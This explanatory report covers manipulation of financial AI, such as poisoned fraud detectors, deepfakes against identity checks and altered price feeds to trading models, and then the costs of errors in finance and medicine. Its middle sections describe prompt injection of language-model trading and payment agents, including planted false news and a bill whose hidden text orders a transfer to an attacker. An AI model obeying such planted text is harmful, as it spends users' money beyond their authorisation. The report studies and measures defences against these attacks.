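For example, suppose a bank blocks any transfer of more than twice a customer's average, and a customer has made ten transfers averaging €100. A thief who controls the account can take €200. This raises the average to €109 and the limit to €218, so the next theft can be slightly larger. If the customer makes no other transfers and notices nothing, the limit reaches €382 after ten thefts, each at the limit, and the thief has taken about €2,800.

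Paladini and colleagues simulated a more sophisticated version using real transfers from an Italian bank and artificial frauds. Their attacker watched each victim's past transfers, imitated them and tested each planned theft on a stand-in model, lowering the amount until that model classified it as legitimate. After each retraining of the bank's detector, the attacker tried to steal more.

With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole up to €1 million from thirty customers. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the detector caught the attack between 55% and 91% of the time, but often too late. Some attacks lasted a couple of months, and the average sum stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the detector and the attacker's strategy. As a defence, the researchers added artificial frauds, made by modifying honest transfers, to the training data. This reduced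 the thefts against most detectors, but false positives rose by 13% to 83%.

These sums depend heavily on the assumption that the bank protects a victim only after its own detector raises an alarm. Real customers check their balances and complain, which stops the thefts and corrects the label. The attack would work best on accounts whose owners rarely check them.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that poisoning is practical. They argue that even many fraudsters working together could hardly add enough payments to influence a model trained on all of a bank's traffic. This is a good argument against an attack on the whole model, but it is weaker against the attack that Paladini and colleagues describe, which needs to change the detector's output for only a few customers, whose histories are short.

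Some experiments also give the attacker control over labels. The survey of financial AI by Zeng and colleagues cites one in which flipping 5% of the labels at random cut an insurance-fraud detector's sensitivity from 88% to 47%. If 100 of 10,000 claims were fraudulent, random flipping at that rate would relabel about five frauds as honest and 495 honest claims as fraudulent, so most of the claims labelled as fraud in the training set would be honest. Missed fraud has a different effect, because it only leads to frauds being labelled as honest.

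Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, read a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction, so poisoned examples may cause errors without any retraining. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026), ten poisoned examples among 2,000 made two such models pass at least 96% of malicious cases that carried the attacker's trigger. The data were network traffic records, and the attacker could choose the labels. When the attacker could only select genuine, correctly labelled examples, accuracy did not fall systematically.

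### Gaming the score and testing stolen cards

People can also improve a credit score without lying. Card companies commonly report balances to credit bureaus once a month. A cardholder who repays just before the report appears to owe less than one who repays a week later, even if both spend and repay the same amounts. This is lawful, and the balance is accurate on the day it is reported.

Researchers often treat such behaviour and fraud as one problem, as Baviskar does in listing "customers gaming scorecards" alongside fraudsters as attackers. It is more useful to ask whether the record is true and whether the borrower has become a safer risk. If the applicant in the worked example asks for €9,000 instead of €12,000, they change an input to get under the threshold, but the lender also has less to lose. Overstating their income changes the score but not the risk. Timing a repayment falls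 between the two, since the record is true but the borrower is no safer.

A robustness test can't distinguish these cases, because a lower card balance has the same effect on the score whatever the reason for it. But the lender can respond to them differently, by asking for proof of income to catch a lie and by using the average balance over several months so that the repayment date matters less.

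A thief who tries a hundred stolen cards and learns nothing from the refusals is relying on the fraud detector's ordinary errors. If the detector's sensitivity is 92%, about eight of the hundred payments will get through. Lunghi and colleagues describe a more methodical fraudster who uses a batch of stolen cards to find out which payments the model classifies as genuine, then adapts. This is a black-box evasion attack, even though the fraudster computes nothing.

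The main drawback of this approach for attackers is that it gets cards blocked. If half of 1,000 test payments led to a block, the attacker would lose 500 stolen cards. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) describes a way to automate the process with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and observing the results. At the time, few studies had examined attacks on card-fraud detectors, and the main ones had all targeted the same detection system.

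## What can manipulation do to identity checks, trading models and payment agents?

Fraud detectors and credit models mostly score records that a bank or credit bureau has compiled. Identity checks, trading models and payment agents rely much more on outside material, such as a stranger's video, a news feed or an emailed invoice. The evidence on identity checks comes mainly from real crimes, and that on trading models and payment agents mainly from simulations.

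### Identity checks

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks applicants to photograph an identity document and then record a short video of their face. A face-matching model converts each face into a list of numbers. The model is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person, and the bank accepts the applicant if the similarity is above a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, such as those whose document photo is ten years old.

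Face matching alone would accept a printed photograph of the right person, so banks add a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera. A passive test looks for signs of a fake in the picture, such as glare from a screen. An active test gives the applicant an unpredictable instruction, such as to turn their head or read out a number.

An attacker can hold a mask or a screen up to the camera, or bypass the camera. Virtual webcam software can feed a prepared video directly into the bank's application, so there is no screen glare to detect. Some face-swapping software works live, so the false face turns when the attacker's face turns.

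An attacker using a synthetic identity, which mixes real and invented personal details, can put a generated face on a false driving licence and then animate the same face for the video. The face-matching model correctly matches the two faces, so a more accurate model would not help. The bank would have to check the licence with its supposed issuer, or notice that the rest of the applicant's profile doesn't fit.

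FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, issued an alert about deepfake fraud in November 2024. Banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that appeared to be AI-generated, then used the accounts to launder money from cheque, card and loan fraud. The alert doesn't give the number of cases or the amount of money involved. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked the documents used to open an account, so they probably missed others.

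In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a scheme in which criminals had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. The criminals had used deepfakes at least 20 times to get past face recognition. The face recognition service ID.me counted far more attempts, but its figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

### False orders and altered prices

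Many trading models read the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. One simple signal is the imbalance between the two sides:

(shares wanted − shares offered) / (shares wanted + shares offered).

If buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 500, the imbalance is zero. An attacker who adds false orders to buy another 1,500 raises it to 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6, which suggests that the price is about to rise. A model that responds by buying pushes the price up. The attacker then sells at the higher price and cancels the false orders.

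Traders call this spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, who had used a program to place large orders and quickly cancel them. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) showed on a simulated order book that orders designed to mislead a model can harm other participants. Real order books are harder to manipulate because they could change completely before an attacker finishes placing the orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) notes that this limited an earlier attack of this kind to thinly traded stocks.

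Nehemya and colleagues instead altered the price data on its way to the model. They trained three neural networks to use 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time. An attacker has no time to compute a new change for each minute's prices, so the researchers computed one fixed pattern from 120 past samples and added it to later data.

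The changes were about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents for a group of stocks averaging $141. With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although the price rose in only half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Such small changes can matter because prices barely move in five minutes. If a share's average price goes from $141.00 to $141.01, the rise is 0.007%, and adding 0.02% to the second figure makes it almost four times as large.

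On IBM and Apple shares, patterns computed for one network also worked on the other two at least 93% of the time. The researchers think this is because all three networks used the same code to prepare the data. Traders who build on the same open-source software could also share a weakness.

The attack requires control of the data feed, which a dishonest broker or an intruder between the broker and the trader might have. A trader could expose it by comparing prices from several brokers, though this costs money. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) describes malware inside the software library that runs the model, where it could alter prices after such a comparison. Nehemya and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results don't show how much money a trader would lose.

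### Planted news

Language-model traders read news and social media, so an attacker may be able to reach them with a public post. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and tested it on 15 US stocks. False information changed 62% of its decisions, while planted instructions (prompt injection) changed 14%. Two invented reports of about 30 words each changed the decision on every stock in every run. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does little to protect it from false news, because a trading agent is supposed to act on news.

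These rates count any change in the action or the number of shares, including a switch from buying to doing nothing. When the researchers removed the source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, though they tested each wording only five times, on a single stock.

More capable models were still vulnerable. Five of the strongest attacks changed 65% of decisions with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false items were labeled as adversarial, but changed it 46% of the time when they appeared as ordinary headlines. A test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

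To estimate the financial effect, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. Each simulated account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The table shows how a sustained campaign of false news changed each account's final value.

| Stock | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
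| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The attacker could largely decide what the agent traded, but not whether the trades made money. False good news mostly made the victims richer, because the agent bought shares that happened to rise. Micron alone accounted for more than half of the total gain. The accounts also became riskier, and their largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. False bad news cost victims an average of 3% of their account.

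In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) simulated a month of trading with $5,000 and about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. The trading agent earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% with no news and 5.26% when the researchers planted false stories. The difference between genuine and false news was a little over $300. The agent with genuine news had at one point put almost 80% of its money into a single stock, so a few lucky trades may explain much of that difference.

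### Why real losses could differ

In these simulations, prices follow their historical path regardless of the false news. In a real market, other traders would react to it too. Suppose a false report sends a share from $100 to $97, and the price recovers once the company denies the story. An agent that sells at $97 and buys back at $100 loses $3 a share. In a replay of a day when the price stayed at $100, the same two trades would cost nothing. The simulations may understate the losses from a story that many traders believe.

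A false news report can move markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, then quickly recovered.

The simulations could also overstate the danger. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false story with up to 240 other headlines without weakening its effect, but none of those headlines contradicted it, as a company's denial would. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verified a story's source and checked the story against other outlets. A professional trading firm may do both. Yan and colleagues also left out fees and slippage (the gap between the price a trader expects and the price an order gets). Both reduce returns most for agents that trade often.

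It is also unclear what would happen if many agents reacted to the same post. Wang and Saxena estimate that one false item can lead an agent to trade about $16,000 worth of shares. Ten thousand such agents would together place about $160 million of orders in the same direction. Orders of that size would hardly move Apple's share price but might move a small company's a lot.

### How planted text becomes a payment

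A payment agent has permission to spend its user's money, and prompt injection lets an outsider use that permission. In an example from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent opens the file, which adds the bill's text to the model's input alongside the user's request. The bill contains an instruction, written as if from the user, to transfer money to the attacker's account.

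If the model follows the message, it generates a tool call, a structured request containing a recipient and an amount. If the payment software checks only that the request comes from an agent the user has authorised, it sends the money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, and argues that filtering out malicious text without limiting what the agent may do addresses only the symptom. In the *AutoDojo* example, a filter removed the message before the model could act on it. But an attacker can reword a message, and the benchmark also includes attacks that adapt their wording.

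Cryptographic signatures don't protect a purchase from manipulation that happens before the user signs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol secures purchases with signed mandates, which record what the user authorised. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent that used this protocol and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted text changed the agent's ranking of products every time. A customer could then sign a valid mandate for a product that a dishonest seller had moved to the top of the list.

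### Tests of payment agents

Published success rates for attacks on payment agents range from well under 1% to over 40%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers test the agents. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 31 simulated financial workflows, with databases that the agents could change. In the payment workflows, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.1% against two Qwen3 models. The breakdown by type of work is approximate, because the paper's appendix lists a review of cross-border transfers under securities rather than payments.

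The same study tested three guard models, which screen requests for signs of an attack. Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks (61%) but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were attacks, it would catch 61 of them and raise nearly 30,000 false alarms.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested the AI agent OpenClaw on live services in *LivePI*. They gave it test accounts for email and chat and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, then planted hostile text in messages, files and web pages. The 169 attacks had five goals, including a transfer from the wallet. The agent ran in turn on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

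All 15 attacks through group chats, including three that asked for a transfer, worked on all five models. The attacker only had to join the group, mention the agent and make the request. On the most resistant model, 18 attacks (10.7%) succeeded, so only three of the other 154 worked. The agent's software may be part of the problem with group chats, since such software can pass a stranger's message to the model in the same role as the owner's instructions.

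Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a check on each action before the agent carried it out. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence either blocked each attack that had previously succeeded or referred it to a person. It interrupted 1% of 899 actions during ordinary work. The researchers had tailored the defence to their own benchmark, so it might do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

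*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) isolated the effect of a payment check. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to persuade a payment agent to send money to recipients that its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attempts in a simulated bank with 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under rules that allowed some recipients and not others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the check, or about 0.2%. When a fixed program compared each transfer with the rules before it went through, the models still requested forbidden transfers, but the program refused them and none went through in 69,297 runs.

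Uchibeke works for the company that develops the check, but the result is plausible, since persuasive wording can't change the result of looking up a recipient on a list. The low rate without the check is not comparable with the rates in the other benchmarks. The contestants addressed the agent directly instead of planting text in something it read, and most of their attempts were ineffective. Two of 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers.

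A list of approved recipients also leaves some attacks possible. Under the strictest rules that still allowed payments, the agent requested a payment in 79% of runs without the check, nearly always to the approved recipient. The rules permitted these payments, and the test didn't assess whether they were justified. A list wouldn't stop an agent from paying a supplier twice or paying for goods that never arrived.

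### The record of real attacks

In many crimes reported in the news as AI attacks on banks, the criminal only uses AI as a tool. An attack on a bank's AI involves manipulating a model that the bank relies on.

The intrusions into South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 appear to be of the second kind. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, an AI agent made for security testing, with several language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into services, including a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for bank staff. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000.

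The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that at least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local reports. It is not certain that one person carried out all the attacks. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity and the total amount of stolen data were still unconfirmed in early October. None of these accounts describes any manipulation of a bank's own models.

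Other large crimes also used AI mainly as a tool rather than a target. CrowdStrike's *2026 Financial Services Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributes the theft of billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025 to groups linked to North Korea, which used AI to deceive people on a large scale. FinCEN cites the case of an employee who paid out $25 million after being fooled by a deepfake of the company's finance chief on a video call.

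The clearest real attacks on financial AI are on identity checks, although the FinCEN alert doesn't make clear how often the fakes fooled software rather than staff. Spoofing is also well documented, and its victims can include trading programs. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals abusing companies' own language models, including a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, but it doesn't single out banks. The evidence on payment agents is still mostly experimental.

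Real attacks are probably more common than public records show, because US banks must keep their reports of suspicious activity confidential and a successful attack on a fraud detector can look like an ordinary error. Attacks on agents may become easier to trace if banks keep better records. US regulators have begun asking whether banks can track and audit their agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

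## What does a wrong answer cost in medicine and in finance?

The harm from a false negative can range from a modest refund, when a bank misses a card fraud, to a patient's death, when a cancer is missed. False alarms range just as widely, from a declined card to unnecessary surgery. An institution has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other when it sets a decision threshold. The severity of each error also determines how much harm an attacker can add by causing it.

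### When to act on a score

Suppose a model gives a case a probability p of being fraud, default or disease. A false negative costs C_FN, a false positive costs C_FP, and correct answers cost nothing. If the institution acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

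which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also allows for the costs and benefits of correct answers. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, whether the false alarm costs £1 or £1 million. The size of the costs does affect how much to spend on preventing errors.

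The German loan data that Cartella and colleagues attacked, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, set the cost of accepting a customer who turns out to be a bad risk at 5 and the cost of refusing a good one at 1. The lender should therefore refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%.

Elkan points out that these costs are inconsistent. A bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, but the table gives refusal a cost of 1 for a good customer and 0 for a bad one. A bank that lends to one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each, gains 1 and loses 5, so it ends up 4 worse off. A bank that lends to four good customers ends up 4 better off, a difference of 8. The published table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

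The mistake does not affect the threshold. Suppose refusing a loan costs nothing, lending to a good customer earns 1, and lending to a bad one loses 5. The bank should then refuse when 5p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one in six, as before. But adding up the published costs to estimate a bank's losses from an attack gives the wrong total.

The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, and a model trained on these data won't give them for a real bank's customers. Bad loans make up 30% of the sample. The R documentation page *german* notes that this is far above the bank's true share and that the loans date from 1973 to 1975. Suppose the true share among a lender's applicants is 5%, and good and bad applicants otherwise resemble those in the sample. The odds of default are then about an eighth of the model's estimate, and an applicant with a score of 17% has a true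 risk of 2.4%. The lender should refuse only applicants who score above 62%. Fraud models need the same correction if their developers have added frauds to the training data.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, a card company that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves an honest payment earns 2% of it. Refusing an honest payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the company should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%, so it should sometimes refuse a large payment that is very probably honest.

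Small thefts are therefore more likely to get through. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 3.8 million. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to stronger customer checks such as one-time passcodes, so they are not evidence that fraudsters are evading models' thresholds.

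### Weighing errors without pricing a life

A hospital can't easily use the formula as it stands, because it would have to put a price on a missed cancer. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) avoids this by starting from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, and inferring from it how the patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment.

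Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the method with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is then

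sensitivity × prevalence − w × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence),

where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease and w is the odds at the threshold, here 1/9. The result is in units of cancers found, with a deduction for each unnecessary biopsy.

In their hypothetical example, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 100 men, the test finds four of the ten cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. Its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3, equivalent to finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man finds all ten cancers but has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0. A man who is more worried about cancer might want a biopsy at a risk of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. At those odds, the test has a net benefit of 3.5 and biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 5.3, so he would do better to skip the test and have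 the biopsy.

The method doesn't require a monetary value for a missed cancer, but using it still means missing some cancers in exchange for doing fewer biopsies. With a threshold of 10%, men with a 9% risk don't get a biopsy, though about one in eleven of them has a high-grade cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Because AI support found more cancers with no more false alarms, it has the higher net benefit at any threshold, so the exchange rate between missed cancers and false alarms doesn't affect the comparison. However, some of the extra cancers might never have harmed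 the women who had them. The trial did not measure this, or deaths from breast cancer.

Net benefit can also reveal damage that the AUC does not. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The AUC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told that his risk is 4% and decides against a biopsy. An attacker who lowered all of a hospital's scores together could do the same harm.

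### What an attacker adds

An attack lowers a model's sensitivity only for the cases the attacker manipulates. If a is the share of true cases that the attacker manipulates, s is the ordinary sensitivity and s_a is the sensitivity under attack, then

misses = cases × [(1 − a)(1 − s) + a(1 − s_a)].

The same formula works for false alarms, with non-cases in place of cases and specificity in place of sensitivity. That version applies to claimants who want a model to confirm a disease they don't have.

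A hypothetical bank faces 1,000 frauds, 200 of which fraudsters have manipulated to evade its detector. The detector catches 80% of ordinary frauds but only 10% of manipulated ones, so the bank misses 160 of the 800 ordinary frauds and 180 of the 200 manipulated ones. It misses 340 in total, compared with 200 if none had been manipulated.

In a hypothetical screening programme with 100 cancers and a sensitivity of 90%, the model would be expected to miss 10. If an attacker alters one woman's scan so that the model is certain to miss her cancer, the expected number of misses rises to 10.9. The increase is 0.9 because the model already had a 10% chance of missing that cancer.

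Nobody watching the programme's averages would notice the extra misses, because the number of missed cancers typically varies by about three from one group of 100 cancers to the next by chance. Even if the attacker hid one cancer in every hundred, the programme would need to follow about 4,400 cancers before the extra misses clearly stood out. The bank's misses vary by only about 13, so 140 more would be obvious, provided customers reported them.

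The screening attack may still do more harm. At the average UK card loss of £158, the 140 extra frauds cost about £22,000. The screening attack causes 0.9 extra misses on average, so it does more harm if the harm from one missed cancer is valued at more than about £24,600. NICE, the body that decides which treatments are good value for the health service in England, has long considered £20,000 to £30,000 an acceptable price for one extra year of healthy life. By that measure, the attack on a single scan does more harm than the 140 frauds if the woman loses about a year of healthy life because of the missed diagnosis.

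The £22,000 is probably too low, because a fraudster who makes the effort to fool a detector will try to steal more than average. Suppose each of the 200 manipulated frauds is for £1,000 and each of the others is for £158. The bank would lose about £65,000 if the detector worked normally on all of them, and about £205,000 with the attack. The attack therefore more than triples the money lost, although it raises the number of missed frauds by only 70%.

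Honest customers can also lose from an attack, because it makes the model's probabilities wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 loan applicants a 5% risk of default, well below the one-in-six threshold. Fifty of them will default. If another 150 applicants who will default manipulate their forms to get the same score, the group contains 200 defaulters out of 1,150, or 17%, which is above the threshold. The lender would do better to refuse the whole group, including 950 people who would have repaid.

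### Missed diagnoses and overtreatment

Nearly all the evidence on the real cost of diagnostic errors concerns ordinary medical care, not attacks or AI. It shows what an extra error might cost, but not how many errors attackers cause.

In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated that missed and delayed diagnoses kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. This is the most cited estimate of serious harm. They multiplied the 13.7 million new cases a year of vascular events, infections and cancers by the share of patients who suffer serious harm from a diagnostic error, which averaged 4.4%, and got about 600,000 people. They then scaled this figure up because other studies suggested that these three types of disease account for about three-quarters of all serious harm from misdiagnosis.

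The plausible range is from 598,000 to just over a million, and more cautious assumptions gave an estimate of 549,000. The disease counts date from 2012 to 2014, and some of the error rates come from other countries.

The risk of a missed diagnosis also varies greatly between diseases. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, Newman-Toker says clinicians miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes. An attack that hid a stroke would therefore be harder to distinguish from ordinary error than one that hid a heart attack.

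Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only misses. *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety* (Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper, also estimates the cost of false alarms and unnecessary treatment, as a share of health spending in a typical rich country.

| Type of error | Share of health spending |
|---|---|
| Wrong or delayed diagnosis | 11% |
| Unnecessary tests, and treatment for overdiagnosed conditions | 5.5% |
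| Conditions that health services systematically overlook | 1% |
| Total | 17.5% |

The total would be about $870 billion a year in the United States, but its largest part rests on a weak argument. Slawomirski and colleagues start from an earlier OECD estimate that harm to patients costs over 12% of health spending. Removing misdiagnosis leaves 11% for all other harm, such as infections caught in hospital. They then cite Newman-Toker's view that diagnostic errors may cause more deaths than all other harms combined, and conclude that diagnostic errors cost 11% too. But deaths are a poor guide to spending, because a patient who dies quickly after a missed heart attack may cost the health service less than one who survives with a hospital infection. The 5.5% has better support, because surveys and studies of test use suggest that a quarter or more of diagnostic tests are unnecessary.

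Overdiagnosis means finding a real condition that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from an ordinary false alarm, in which further tests show that the patient is healthy. Slawomirski and colleagues cite an estimate that false-positive mammograms and overdiagnosed breast cancers together cost the United States more than $4 billion a year. They also report that thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea rose sharply between 1999 and 2008, after the national insurance scheme began covering thyroid tests. Operations rose too, although more than 90% of the cancers were small. Patients whose whole thyroid is removed need hormone tablets for the rest of their lives.

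The Korean example is relevant to the billing attacks that Finlayson and colleagues imagined. In such an attack, someone alters an image so that an insurer's model approves surgery. The attacker wants money and the insurer pays, but if the surgeon goes ahead, the patient also has an operation they didn't need.

### Fraud losses and the price of stopping fraud

UK Finance reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion from UK customers in 2025, in just over 4 million cases. About £703 million was lost to unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, usually with stolen card details. The other £576 million was lost to authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks customers into sending the money themselves. Authorised fraud made up only 6% of cases, but the average loss was about £2,300.

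Banks say they stopped another £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That is a sensitivity of about 70%, measured in money instead of cases. This figure covers all the banks' controls, not only their models, and depends on the banks' own judgement of which blocked payments were fraudulent.

Figures elsewhere are less complete. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put payment fraud across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. In the United States, people reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Many victims never report fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion.

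Because fraud is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can cost a bank more than it saves. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of about one fraud in 10,000 payments. Suppose a bank screens a million payments at that rate, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It stops 80 of the 100 frauds and blocks about 10,000 honest payments. If each fraud stopped saves the bank £158 and each honest payment blocked costs it £20, it saves about £12,600 and loses about £200,000. To break even, it could block no more than 632 honest payments, which requires a specificity of about 99.94%. The cost of false alarms therefore limits how far a bank can lower its threshold for blocking payments in response to an attack.

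The £20 is Elkan's illustrative figure with the currency changed, and there are few good measurements of what blocked payments cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a review of the UK's rules on authorised fraud, found that stronger controls seem to have made some payments slower or more difficult. It found little evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses.

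Wrongly refused loans are harder still to price. In the German table, refusing a good customer costs 1, which covers the lender's lost profit but not the harm to the applicant, who may lose a house or have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the refusal costs the applicant 2 on the same scale, the full cost is 3, and the default risk above which a loan should be refused rises from 17% to 37.5%. Defaults hurt borrowers too, and counting that harm would lower the threshold somewhat. A lender has no commercial reason to make either adjustment, because it would lose money on every group of borrowers with a default risk above 17%.

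For money laundering, the largest cost of a miss is often a fine. The bank doesn't lose the laundered money, and may earn fees on it. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering. Such penalties punish a bank for a poor system rather than for each payment it misses. A bank can fail to detect a thousand laundering payments at little cost, then face a very large penalty when investigators conclude that its monitoring was inadequate. The threshold formula fits money laundering poorly because it assumes a fixed cost per miss.

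### Who pays, and how that changes the threshold

British banks have to refund most losses from unauthorised fraud, and FF News cites UK Finance research showing that they refund more than 98% of cases in full. The customer doesn't need to explain how the thief got past the bank's fraud detector. A successful attack on the detector therefore costs the bank money directly.

Authorised fraud used to be different, because the customer had made the payment. Since October 7, 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim, if the money went between UK accounts. By the end of March 2026, firms had returned 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). Across all authorised fraud in 2025, including scams the rules don't cover, banks returned 61% of the money, according to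 City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

In much of Europe, customers bear more of the loss. According to the EBA, they bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because criminals had tricked them into making the transfers. For card fraud, customers bore 38% of the losses overall, according to the law firm PwC Legal, but their share ranged from 12% in one country to more than 87% in another.

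These rules affect the threshold at which a bank has reason to block a transfer. Suppose a transfer is for €1,000 and blocking it would cost the bank €20 if it were honest. If the bank must refund the whole loss from fraud, it should block the transfer when the probability of fraud is above 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. If the customer bears 85% of the loss, a missed fraud costs the bank €150, and the threshold rises to 20 / 170, or about 12%. Using the same model, the bank would therefore block a transfer with a 10% chance of being fraudulent if it had to refund the whole loss, but would allow it if the customer bore 85%.

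The British experience suggests that banks respond to this incentive. A review by Frontier Economics concluded that the refund rules had strengthened the commercial case for anti-fraud technology. According to the summary published by the regulator, the PSR, the policy has reduced losses by an estimated £73 million a year. Firms that had previously had the most fraud improved the most.

Yet UK Finance recorded a 19% rise in authorised fraud losses in 2025. Both findings can be true if losses would have risen faster without the rules. UK Finance also counts a scam in the year a bank confirms it, so some of the 2025 cases began before the rules took effect. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 on changes to the policy.

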